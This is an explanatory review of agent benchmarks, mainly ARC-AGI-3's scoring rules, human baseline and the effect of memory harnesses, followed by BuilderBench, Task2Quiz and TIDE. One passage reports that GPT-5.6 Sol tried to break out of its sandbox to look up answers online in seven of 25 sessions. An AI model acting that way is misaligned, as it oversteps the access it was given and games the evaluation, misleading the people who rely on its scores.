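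The difference affects only agents that beat the human baseline on at least one level, because they earn extra credit that can offset a poor result on another. In a five-level game, an agent that earns the maximum on the first four levels can still score 100% if it takes about 20% more actions than the baseline on the last level under a 115% limit, or 68% more under a 132% limit. Under either rule, a score of 100% doesn't mean that the agent matched the human baseline on every level.

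### The human study

The foundation recruited members of the public in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. They received $115 to $140, plus $5 for every game they completed. The technical report counts 486 participants, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants. Half of the attempts lasted less than seven and a half minutes.

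People received the same basic instructions as the models and no bonus for using few actions. However, they had more games to complete before the session ended, which discouraged them from thinking for too long. A model isn't under this time pressure, so it can save actions by reasoning at length.

At launch, the baseline for each level was the number of actions the second-best person took. The foundation changed this on April 14, 2026, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). The new baseline is the upper median of the action counts of the people who completed the level. This is the middle count, or the higher of the two middle counts if an even number of people completed it. With four or five people, it is the third-lowest count.

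The foundation made the change because luck could decide a player's score when the baseline came from one of the two fastest people. In at least one level, players couldn't tell at the start which route was shortest, and a wrong first choice made the minimum impossible however well they played afterwards. The foundation also raised the limit on level scores from 100% to 115% at the same time, because under the old limit a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one could not reach 100% overall.

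The new rule makes a large difference when many people complete a level. If ten people do, for example, the baseline moves from second place to sixth. If only two or three do, the upper median is still second place, so the baseline doesn't change. Only two or three people completed the last level in five of the 25 public games, and the last level has the largest weight.

### What "humans score 100%" means

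ARC Prize's launch announcement, *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports: "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The first figure means that people can solve every game, while the second is an average efficiency score. *momom2's shortform* objects that people score 100% by definition, since the baseline comes from their own play, and that ARC Prize doesn't report an average person's score. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* makes a similar complaint about the previous benchmark, where 100% also meant that at least two people had solved each task.

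The published data for the public games show how much the two meanings differ. People attempted these games 342 times and finished them 145 times (42%). All ten people who tried r11l finished it, but only two of fourteen finished bp35.

These data also set a rough upper limit on the average human score. Five of the public games had exactly ten attempts each, and the foundation lists how many levels each player completed. Even if all those players had been perfectly efficient, the environment cap would have limited their average to about 67%. Their real average must be lower, because many of them took more actions than the baseline. From the published graphs, momom2 estimated 40% to 80%, so the true figure for these games is probably in the lower or middle part of that range. The average may be even lower for the private games, which are harder.

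The foundation replies that it claims only that people can solve the games, and that typically five or more out of about ten do. This is accurate for the public set, where the median is five. But a reader who compares 100% with 0.26% will overestimate the gap between an average person and a model. The gap was still very large at launch, since even 40% is more than a hundred times 0.26%.

### Volunteers and squaring

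Critics have also questioned the choice of participants. People who volunteer to spend 90 minutes on unfamiliar games may be better at them than the average person, and the foundation left out sessions in which people rushed with little effort. Both would make the baseline harder to match. ARC Prize answers that the participants varied in age, education, income and occupation, and that nobody told them the study was related to AI. In an online thread, Chollet adds that many were unemployed or underemployed. The participants were clearly not an academic elite, but they weren't necessarily a representative sample.

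Squaring the ratio has a larger effect on scores. An agent that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25% for a level instead of 50%. *ARC-AGI-3* defends squaring as a way to separate near-human play from much less efficient play and to penalise brute force. Chollet also calls the formula fairly standard because it derives from SPL, a measure of how directly a robot reaches its destination. SPL is a precedent for scoring efficiency, but it uses the ratio of path lengths without squaring it.

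*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), a paper on agents for these games, points out that the square also penalises exploration, although the player has to explore to learn the rules. The human baseline includes exploration, so an agent loses points only if it explores more than people do. An agent that tests each theory twice before relying on it could still lose many points.

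Because of the square, very different performances can also get the same score. An agent that completes an entire game with three times the human number of actions scores 11%, while one that completes only two of five levels, at human efficiency, scores 20%. The first agent would be more useful for many practical purposes, so it helps to know how many levels an agent completed as well as its RHAE.

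### Launch results

Every model the foundation tested at launch in March 2026 scored below 1% on the semi-private games. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the scores as first published, and the technical report of April 20 gives slightly different ones.

| Model | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |
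| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.00% | 0.10% |

The new scoring rules can't explain all of the differences, because they could only raise a score or leave it unchanged, and GPT-5.4's score went down. The foundation may have run the models again, in which case the order of the four models depends partly on chance.

In a six-level game, completing the tutorial at human efficiency earns 1/21 of the game's score, or about 4.8%. If all the games had six levels, an agent could reach 0.5% overall by doing this in one game out of ten and failing everything else. So these models had learned almost nothing the benchmark could measure. Their scores are now out of date, and some later systems complete all the public games.

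### What the replays showed

The foundation then examined 160 recordings of two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. For each public game, the team wrote a correct strategy, had coding agents compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three kinds of failure.

The most common failure was to notice what an action did without working out what it was for. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container of paint and dip it to reproduce a pattern. By its sixth step, Opus had seen that one action turned the container and another poured the paint, but it never combined the two into a plan and scored zero.

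Both models also mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as Breakout, in which the player hits a ball to destroy bricks, and wasted actions testing rules that didn't apply. The designers had tried to make outside knowledge useless, but here it misled the models, so the low scores reflect interference from what they learned in training as well as a failure to learn the new games.

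Opus sometimes completed a level without understanding it. In ka59, it finished the first level in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to push objects and match shapes, but it kept clicking on the targets and never recovered. It scored 2.04% for the game. Since the first of the seven levels is worth 1/28 of the game's score, this implies a human baseline of about 28 actions, so Opus was not much slower than people despite its misunderstanding. In terms of the update rule, it carried forward in s a false belief that nothing in the first level had contradicted.

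In ar25, Opus recognised one of the rules, mirrored movement, by its fourth step. But its score of 0.15% implies that it took more than four times as many actions as people to complete the first level.

The foundation also says that Opus tended to settle on a theory too soon, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but didn't act on it. In ar25, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect and then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. This contrast between the models is less certain than the individual examples. GPT-5.5 doesn't return its reasoning in the standard test, so the team used a separate mode that asked it to describe how it interpreted the game and what it might try next. A model that has to explain itself at every turn may well mention more possibilities than it would otherwise have considered.

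## ARC-AGI-3: how memory settings changed the scores

No model scored above 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when the benchmark launched in March 2026. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with one harness and 70.3% with another. Both harnesses offered the same actions in the same kind of game, but they differed mainly in how much of the model's earlier thinking it could use on its next move.

The set of games also matters when comparing scores. Official scores come from the 55 semi-private games, while outside teams mostly report results on the 25 public ones.

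### What the standard harness kept and dropped

On each turn, the foundation's standard harness sends the model the current grid and a record of earlier turns. The model reasons privately, then writes a reply containing its next action. The harness saves the reply and discards the private reasoning, so a plan carries over to later turns only if the model wrote it in the reply.

The harness also drops the oldest messages once the record passes 175,000 characters, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). A screen has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so the record holds at most 42 screens at one character per cell. People need about 50 actions for the sixth level of vc33. A model that took as many actions would lose the opening moves from its record before it finished the level.

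The model might infer that a door stays open only while a box stands on a plate, then reply with just "left". On the next turn, the grids show that the box has moved, but the model has to infer again why it was pushing the box. In the update rule, s contains recent grids and replies but not the reasoning behind them.

### OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol

With the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games in July and 13.3% on the public ones. The low scores puzzled OpenAI, because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished Pokémon FireRed. The company reran the public games with two settings from its own products, one that keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation and one that compacts old history instead of deleting it.

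Sol's score rose to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens because it no longer had to reinterpret the game before every action. It completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

In OpenAI's tests, the score rose from 13.3 with reasoning dropped and old history deleted to 38.3 with reasoning kept and old history compacted. OpenAI gives no score for changing only one of these settings, so we can't tell how much each contributed, or whether one helps only in combination with the other.

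OpenAI also estimated from the official game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. That is near the bottom of momom2's range of 40% to 80% but still above Sol's improved score.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2% on the official leaderboard. Sol played the public games with OpenAI's harness, while Opus 5 played the semi-private games with the standard one. The choice of games could explain some or all of Sol's eight-point lead, because even with the standard harness, Sol had scored much higher on the public games than on the semi-private ones.

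### GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses

In September, the foundation ran GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games using two of the foundation's own harnesses. The new one, the Provider Adapter, uses the memory features that a developer designed for its model. For Astra, it keeps the model's reasoning between requests, in a form the foundation cannot read, and compacts long conversations. The table shows the results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, with scores in per cent and costs in thousands of dollars.

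| Reasoning effort | Score, standard | Score, provider | Cost, standard | Cost, provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | 26.1 | 17.3 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 38.2 | 21.3 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 49.8 | 23.5 |

The foundation's policy is to base each score on a single run, so the small differences among the provider scores mean little. The gap between the harnesses is at least 35 points at every effort level, which is far too large and consistent to be luck.

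The best run cost about $342 per game. The foundation paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses.

With reasoning set to none, the provider harness still produced 96.7%, 34 points above Astra's best score with the standard harness. Constantin (2026) concludes in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the harness mattered more than reasoning effort. The result also complicates OpenAI's explanation. If Astra did no private reasoning at this setting, the harness had none to preserve, so compaction or some other difference must have produced the gain from 35.2% to 96.7%. If Astra still reasoned a little, the setting's name is misleading. The table doesn't show whether it did.

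Oddly, Astra also did better with no reasoning than with low effort when using the standard harness. Perhaps a model with no private reasoning reasons in its replies instead, which the harness keeps. The high cost of the no-reasoning run would fit this explanation, but each setting was run only once, so some of the difference could be chance.

Astra invented a shorthand for the notes it carried forward. In the game s5i5, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" to record planned changes to two mechanisms, identified by their colour numbers. Other notes listed the coordinates of controls or the direction the player was facing.

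The foundation compared Astra's action counts with people's only for the provider harness at maximum effort. Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before launch, the foundation expected models to need many more actions than people even once they could solve the games. It now finds that a leading model that understands a game usually plays it about as efficiently as people do. People played under time pressure that Astra did not face.

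Constantin notes that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the models used different harnesses. With the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement for less than two months.

### The official scores in late 2026

TecStudio (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3*, reported on 18 November that the model was the first to reach 100%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the model's score with the standard harness and two competitors' results. The table adds GPT-6 Astra's best scores for comparison.

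| Model | Standard harness | Provider harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini 4 Argon by 20.5 points with the standard harness but by only 2.5 with the provider harness, where neither has much room left to improve. The standard scores still separate the models, but we can't tell from them whether Fable 5.2 is better at working out games or just at writing down what it will need later. The foundation is developing ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to release in early 2027.

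### Schema: memory in the form of a program

Outside teams had reached nearly 100% on the public games by July, with harnesses that did more than preserve the history. *Schema* has the backbone write down its understanding of a game as a program. Given the current screen oₜ, an action aₜ and the program's own stored information zₜ, the program P predicts the next screen:

(ôₜ₊₁, zₜ₊₁) = P(zₜ, oₜ, aₜ)

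The harness replays all the recorded moves through the program P and lists every wrong prediction, and the agent revises P until the list is empty. The agent can then use P to search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. When the agent plays this sequence in the real game, the harness checks each screen against the prediction and cancels the rest of the plan at the first mismatch. Replaying and searching use no game actions, so they don't lower the score.

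The July announcement by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, gives 98.98% for Claude models and 95.35% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Each score combines two configurations. If a game's score fell below 80, the team ran it again with a stronger model or more reasoning effort and kept the higher result. The later paper reports each configuration separately, again on the public games:

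| Backbone | Developer's coding harness | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7 | 99.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3 | 96.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4 | 91.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4 | 86.1 |

These configurations scored between 1.2% and 20.2% with the standard harness. The coding harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, let the agent run programs and keep notes in files, so those two abilities explain only part of Schema's advantage.

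To see which parts mattered, the team removed them one at a time and had Opus 4.8 play the ten public games that took humans the most actions.

| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9 |
| No check against past moves | 62.3 |
| No search for plans | 59.2 |
| Notes in prose instead of a program | 58.8 |
| No stop after a wrong prediction | 52.4 |

Removing the stop hurt performance the most. In ls20, the agent assumed it could refuel more than once at the same station. Without the stop, it kept going for 42 actions after the game first contradicted its program, went back to an empty station and ran out of energy.

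The program also stayed useful for a long time. In MazeBench, a world of 256 connected rooms, GPT-6 Astra learned that the player slides on ice until something stops it. About 25,000 actions and at least 20 compactions later, it used the same rule to plan a 38-action route through a different ice maze, and every prediction was correct. After about 20,000 actions, its program had 2,012 lines, while a version that wrote in prose had 6,133 lines of notes.

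### Other custom harnesses

NVIDIA (2026) reached 100% on the public games with Claude Opus 5 in AVO, a coding agent it had first used to speed up programs for graphics processors. AVO has persistent memory and a supervisor that can step in when the main agent stops making progress. NVIDIA describes this as a rise from a 30% baseline, but that baseline matches Opus 5's score on the semi-private games, so the two results differ in the games used as well as the harness.

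A much simpler harness did nearly as well. 凤凰网's *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026) describes how the developer Jeremy Berman gave Opus 5 a computer without internet access, a command for taking actions and a log of everything that had happened. Opus 5 scored 96.2% on the public games for $540. While playing, it wrote 269 programs without being told to.

Berman ran GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex the same way, and it scored 73.7%. Schema's team had got 57.4% from Sol in Codex at the same level of effort. The two set-ups may have differed in several ways besides the log, but scores can evidently vary a lot even between two versions of one coding harness. Sol tried to break out of the sandbox and look for answers online in seven of its 25 sessions, which Opus 5 never did.

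Searching a log can be cheaper than keeping the whole history in context. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, stores the history in a file and retrieves only the relevant parts, a method taken from a harness called PRO-LONG. In the PRO-LONG research, the method used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than Schema and another specialised harness, with similar scores. PRO-LONG's developers won first place in the foundation's paper competition.

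### Why public scores are weak evidence

The foundation does not count any of these results as evidence of progress towards general intelligence. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists public scores for ARC-AGI-3, which developers report themselves and the foundation normally doesn't verify. More fundamentally, anyone can study the public games and tune a system to them. The foundation released a program that scores 100% on them just by replaying human moves.

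Systems can also gain knowledge of the games in less obvious ways. Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42% after reading manuals that an agent using GPT-5.6 had written. Manuals may be a good way to share knowledge between agents, but a player with a manual no longer has to discover the rules.

Early tests by the foundation suggest that gains from a custom harness may not carry over to other games. Researchers developed harnesses on three public games without seeing the rest. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. An entrant in the offline competition also found that results on the public games did not reliably predict results on the hidden ones.

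None of this means that Schema or AVO depends on knowledge of particular games. Schema also completed all 21 public games in DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules. The same model with a basic harness completed 19. But a score on hidden ARC-AGI-3 games would be much stronger evidence.

It is unclear whether the public or the semi-private games are harder. At launch, the foundation called the public games easier than the others. In its current testing policy, ARC Prize Verified, it describes them as harder than the semi-private games and expects higher scores on the semi-private set. GPT-5.6 Sol's standard scores, 13.3% public and 7.8% semi-private, fit the earlier description better. Adding or subtracting a few points is therefore not a safe way to convert a public score into a semi-private one.

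### The offline competition

The prize competition prevents entrants from tuning a system to the games or using the largest commercial models. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* lists its conditions as hidden games, one graphics processor, nine hours and no network connection. The winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%, according to Faisal, and nobody has claimed the $700,000 grand prize. This score isn't directly comparable with Fable 5.2's 81.2%, because the games, hardware and harness all differ.

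Tufa Labs had also won an earlier prize at the end of June with a system called The Duck. Its harness dropped the oldest messages when the context grew too long, much as the standard harness does. ARC Prize says the model played by writing and running Python in a live session. Variables and functions in such a session can remain after messages are dropped, so the model may have lost less information than Sol did.

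*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. This isn't a score on the 25 public games. The agent tested its theories with short runs of actions. It saved confirmed rules, rejected theories and useful scripts in files that it could still read after its context window filled up and a new one began.

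Frieder removed parts of a 176-billion-parameter model and stored much of the rest at lower precision so that it would fit on one processor. The model wasn't trained on the test games, so anything the agent learned about them had to be in its context or its files. Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices together, so the result doesn't show how much the files contributed.

### Which harness is fairer

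The foundation argues that models from different companies can be compared on equal terms only through a common, minimal interface. With this interface, each model has to decide for itself what is worth writing down, which the foundation believes a future general intelligence should be able to do. Scores from a more elaborate harness may partly reflect the skill of the people who built it.

OpenAI replies that its models learn in training to rely on their earlier reasoning, and that its products preserve that reasoning. On this view, the standard harness disables memory the model was trained to use, so its scores understate how well the model learns. The human study offers some support, since people could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. The provider harness also gives the model no code tools or advice about the games.

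Chollet accepts much of this argument. The Decoder reports that he considers general settings fair if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for ARC-AGI-3, but he rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark. He concedes that using different settings for different companies raises "a potential parity issue", but he finds this acceptable as long as the settings and costs are public. The foundation now publishes both kinds of score.

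An identical interface can still affect models unequally, because discarding private reasoning harms a model that plans privately more than one that plans in its replies. The Decoder mentions a dispute over whether the foundation had tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had. The provider harness has the opposite weakness, because it measures each company's memory system along with its model.

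The standard score better indicates how well a model can perform with only its own visible notes. The provider score is closer to the performance a customer would get from a product that uses the same settings. A company choosing an agent for its stock-keeping software would probably care more about the provider score, although the foundation cautions that these games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

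*ARC-AGI-3* notes that the foundation publishes per-game results only for the public set, so outsiders cannot tell exactly where the harnesses differ. A breakdown of the semi-private results could show, for instance, whether the standard harness fails mainly on long levels, where old moves drop out of the record.

Neither score measures whether an agent gets better at new games after playing others. *Continual-ARC* (2026) tested this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by comparing an agent that stored its experience with one whose memory the harness erased. During a stream of ARC-AGI-3 games, stored experience saved 11% of the budget that learning could have saved. It also saved 13% of the spending on a test with games the agent had already seen, but nothing on held-out games.

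## BuilderBench, Task2Quiz and TIDE: what an agent learns about the world it acts in

An agent can win a game without understanding it. On ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.7 finished a level of the game ka59 while believing that a click teleported its character. Researchers have tried several ways to find out what an agent knows about its environment. BuilderBench sets construction tasks that are very hard to complete without the right knowledge, Task2Quiz quizzes the agent after ordinary tasks, and TIDE mainly analyzes the record of the agent's actions.

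### Building with blocks

*BuilderBench* (Ghugare, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2025) has agents use a simulated robot arm to build structures out of cubes 4 cm wide. The physics simulator MuJoCo calculates how the cubes slide and topple. At each step, the agent reads a table of every cube's position and rotation. It can then tell the arm to place or hold a cube at given coordinates, or move the gripper in small steps.

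The target is a list of coordinates for the centre of each cube in the finished structure. The list doesn't specify how to rotate the cubes, what order to place them in or what will hold them up. Some tasks supply more cubes than the target needs, because the agent has to use the spare ones as supports or counterweights.

One of the 51 tasks, the T-block, needs only three cubes, one at the bottom and two side by side on top of it. The bottom cube extends 2 cm to the left and right of its middle, which puts the centre of mass of each upper cube exactly above an edge, so the upper cubes fall off at the slightest push. Turning the bottom cube by 45° solves this. Its corners then reach 4/√2 ≈ 2.8 cm from the middle, so the centre of mass of each upper cube is about 0.8 cm inside the support.

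Other tasks depend on the order of assembly. To build a leaning tower of seven cubes, the agent has to put up a temporary support, add counterweights, then remove the support and reuse it higher up.

Ghugare and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Agents using Reflexion, a method in which they write lessons after each episode, had three episodes per task. On average, they solved over 90% of the 23 easy tasks, which require only picking and placing. On the 27 hard tasks, nearly every agent scored zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash with Reflexion, solved two. Each agent had only one run per task.

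### Experiments the agents didn't try

In its first episode on the T-block, Opus 4.6 tried and failed three times to put an upper cube straight onto its target. Ghugare, Narasimhan and Eysenbach published some of its notes in *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction*. Opus had noticed that the cubes overlapped by only half, but it planned to place the same cube 2 mm lower or start with the other one. It finally concluded that two cubes out of three was the maximum. In its last notes, it mentioned "angling" as a possible solution but considered it unlikely.

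Ghugare and colleagues conclude that agents always choose the action they expect to solve the task immediately, and don't try things just to see what happens. Their conclusion fits the T-block better than some other cases. In one task, the agent has to keep two cubes in mid-air, which it can do by gripping both at once. Opus suspected an invisible base and planned to test this by placing a cube on it. This was an experiment, though a poor one, because cubes had already landed on the ground at that spot in the first episode.

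The agents may also have lacked ideas more than curiosity. The T-block's solution follows from simple geometry, and the agent knew all the measurements from the start. In 2025, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had to plan five hard tasks, including the T-block, without touching a cube. Neither model wrote a correct plan for any of them, according to Princeton University's original *BuilderBench* project page. Ghugare and colleagues partly allow for this by distinguishing exploration through action from exploration "in thoughts", but the scores combine the two. Researchers could separate them by telling the agent to rotate the bottom cube and seeing whether it can do the rest. They could also change the cubes' friction or weight without telling the agent, so that it would have to experiment because geometry alone would not be enough.

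The agents also had limited time to experiment. In a published example with three cubes, an episode lasts 18 simulated seconds and each placement takes almost three seconds, so the agent can make about six placements per episode.

These were among the strongest models available in March 2026, and newer ones may do much better. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) reports that four agents defeated the game's final dragon after 27 hours, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths. Current models can evidently keep up trial and error for a long time. But the web is full of advice on Minecraft, so the agents had far less to discover than someone who had never heard of the game.

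### Tasks followed by a quiz

In *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested knowledge more directly with a method they call Task2Quiz. They generated 30 text games in which the agent types commands to walk between rooms, open containers and pick things up. The smallest games have three to five rooms and the largest have 16 to 20. Some doors and containers are locked, and some keys are useless.

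The agent first carries out a set of tasks, such as fetching a key from the canteen. A program selects the tasks so that together they take the agent to every room and object it can reach. Each task starts in a fresh copy of the same world, but the agent keeps its memory.

Then comes the quiz. Since a program built the world, it has a full list of facts about it, such as in(apple, kitchen), and can turn each one into a question. The 1,967 questions cover where things are, which rooms connect, in which direction they lie, which key fits which lock, and whether things are open, closed or locked. There are two scores:

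- The task success rate is the number of tasks completed divided by the number of tasks.
- The environment understanding score is the number of quiz answers that match the answer key divided by the number of questions.

The answer key depends on what the agent did. If the agent never entered the kitchen, it could not have seen the apple, so the correct answer to "Where is the apple?" is "non-answerable". The program checks this against the log of the agent's actions, which makes a model grader unnecessary.

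The table shows results in per cent for agents without a memory system. The last three columns are parts of the quiz.

| Backbone | Task success | Understanding | Locations | Connections | Properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.8 | 50.2 | 62.5 | 51.7 | 35.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.8 | 54.3 | 68.4 | 59.5 | 27.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 61.2 | 52.4 | 62.9 | 56.4 | 35.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.4 | 58.6 | 63.4 | 69.9 | 43.7 |

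GPT-5.1 completed twice as many tasks as Qwen3-32B but scored eight points lower on the quiz. GLM-4.6 completed every task in the small worlds and far fewer in the large ones, while its quiz score hardly changed. Liu and colleagues conclude that an agent's ability to complete tasks is different from its knowledge of the world it acts in.

### Why the weakest agent came first in the quiz

Qwen's lead may come from how the answer key works rather than greater skill. When an agent sees less of the world, "non-answerable" is the correct answer to more of its questions.

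Suppose every agent answers half of the answerable questions correctly and declines 70% of the unanswerable ones, as it should. An agent that explores enough to make 90 out of 100 questions answerable scores 45 + 7 = 52. An agent that makes only 30 answerable scores 15 + 49 = 64, although it answers only a third as many questions correctly.

Liu and colleagues' appendix shows that this happens. On questions about connections and directions, agents often visited too few places to see the evidence and scored the point by answering "non-answerable". Qwen has its largest lead on connections, but DeepSeek beats it on locations, where agents had usually seen the evidence. Points for "non-answerable" may also have kept GLM's quiz score steady in the large worlds, since an agent that fails more tasks there probably leaves more rooms unseen.

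So the quiz shows that task success and quiz scores can diverge, but not that Qwen understands its world best. Reporting the two kinds of question separately, along with the share of questions each agent made answerable, would make the comparison much fairer.

Liu and colleagues also blame a lack of exploration for the low scores on properties that an agent can discover only by trying something, such as opening a box to see whether it is locked. But their scoring doesn't penalise an agent that never tried, as long as it admits that it doesn't know. A low score therefore means that agents guessed, forgot what they had seen, or declined questions they should have been able to answer.

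### What memory systems changed

Liu and colleagues then added three memory systems to the open-weight models. The table gives the change in percentage points compared with keeping the whole history in context.

| Memory system | Backbone | Task success | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | GLM-4.6 | −21.9 | −6.2 |
| Mem0 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | −20.5 | −1.8 |
| Mem0 | Qwen3-32B | −16.1 | −3.6 |
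| LangMem | GLM-4.6 | −9.8 | −0.8 |
| LangMem | DeepSeek-V3.2 | −9.4 | −1.9 |
| LangMem | Qwen3-32B | −6.7 | −1.9 |
| A-MEM | GLM-4.6 | −18.3 | −4.1 |
| A-MEM | DeepSeek-V3.2 | −18.3 | +0.3 |
| A-MEM | Qwen3-32B | −16.1 | +1.7 |

Every memory system reduced task success with every backbone model. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because summaries lose details such as which door leads where. That explanation is plausible and consistent with Mem0's poor results on MemoryAgentBench.

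The quiz scores fell much less. They probably understate the damage, because agents that complete fewer tasks are likely to have more questions they can safely decline. Qwen with A-MEM completed only 18% of its tasks and had the highest understanding score of all 13 set-ups.

### Whether an agent would use what it can answer

Even with a perfect answer key, the quiz would share a weakness of recall tests such as LoCoMo, because each question identifies the fact the agent needs, which a task usually doesn't do. An agent with its whole history in context can wait for the question and then find the line where it saw the apple, even if it had no picture of the house while walking around. For such an agent, the quiz partly tests how well it reads its own log, much as MemoryAgentBench tests how well an agent reads someone else's.

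A new task in the same world would be better evidence. If the agent has seen the apple in the kitchen and must now fetch it, it should go straight there, while a copy with an empty memory would have to search. The difference in steps would measure knowledge that the agent uses. Liu and colleagues could run this test in their worlds, since each one already has several tasks.

The robotics benchmark in Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) has a similar design. A model practises each of ten household and industrial tasks for five episodes with a simulated robot and keeps only its notes and code. It then faces ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details, and what it learned counts only if it improves what the robot does. BuilderBench, by contrast, tested its Reflexion agents on the same structure they had practised.

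### Three measures from the record of actions

*TIDE* (2026) tests 17 models for signs of learning within a single episode. Its five environments are stacking blocks, crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole, Sudoku, household chores (AlfWorld) and online shopping (WebShop).

The first measure, Area Under Variation (AUV), rewards agents for succeeding early. If Pₜ is the share of tasks solved within t turns and T is the number of turns allowed, then

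AUV = (1/T) · Σ (Pₜ + Pₜ₊₁)/2, for t from 0 to T − 1

Suppose two agents each solve 80% of their tasks within four turns. The first reaches 40% after one turn and 80% after two, so its AUV is (20 + 60 + 80 + 80)/4 = 60. The second is still at 0% after two turns, then reaches 40% after three and 80% after four, so its AUV is (0 + 0 + 20 + 60)/4 = 20.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 both completed 80.7% of the household chores, but Gemini was faster, with an AUV of 62.9 to DeepSeek's 59.0. Like ARC-AGI-3's score, AUV counts actions but does not count thinking. It also depends on T, which *TIDE* set separately for each environment, from 15 turns for shopping to 60 for chores.

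The Loop Ratio is the share of actions that an agent wastes on repeating itself. A cycle is a series of actions that returns the environment to an earlier state, or a single action that changes nothing. The first cycle doesn't count, since the agent may have learned something from it. If the agent immediately repeats the same cycle, all the actions in the repetition count as a loop. An agent that tries a locked door four times and then takes six useful actions has a Loop Ratio of 3/10.

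The third measure, the Memory Index, is a memory-reset control applied at every turn:

MI = AUV with the full history − AUV with only the task and the current observation

It needs a second run, whereas researchers can calculate the other two from old logs. The table shows five models on the frozen lake.

| Model | Success | AUV | Loop Ratio | Memory Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 97.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 | +3.8 |
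| Phi-4-reasoning | 62.0 | 48.8 | 1.4 | −21.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 61.0 | 49.0 | 37.7 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 59.0 | 46.1 | 32.0 | +3.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 6.0 | 4.6 | 63.3 | −1.5 |

Phi-4-reasoning and the larger Qwen model have almost the same success rate and AUV, but they fail in different ways that a developer would want to know about. Over a third of Qwen's actions were in loops. Phi hardly ever looped, but its history hurt its performance. Without that history, its AUV would have been 48.8 + 21.9 = 70.7, close to DeepSeek's.

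### What the loops and the histories showed

*TIDE* reports that larger models loop less than smaller ones from the same family, but its results are more mixed. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen model looped less than the 4-billion one in block stacking (1.0% versus 15.8%) but more on the frozen lake. The strongest models, from DeepSeek and Google, had almost no loops in any environment.

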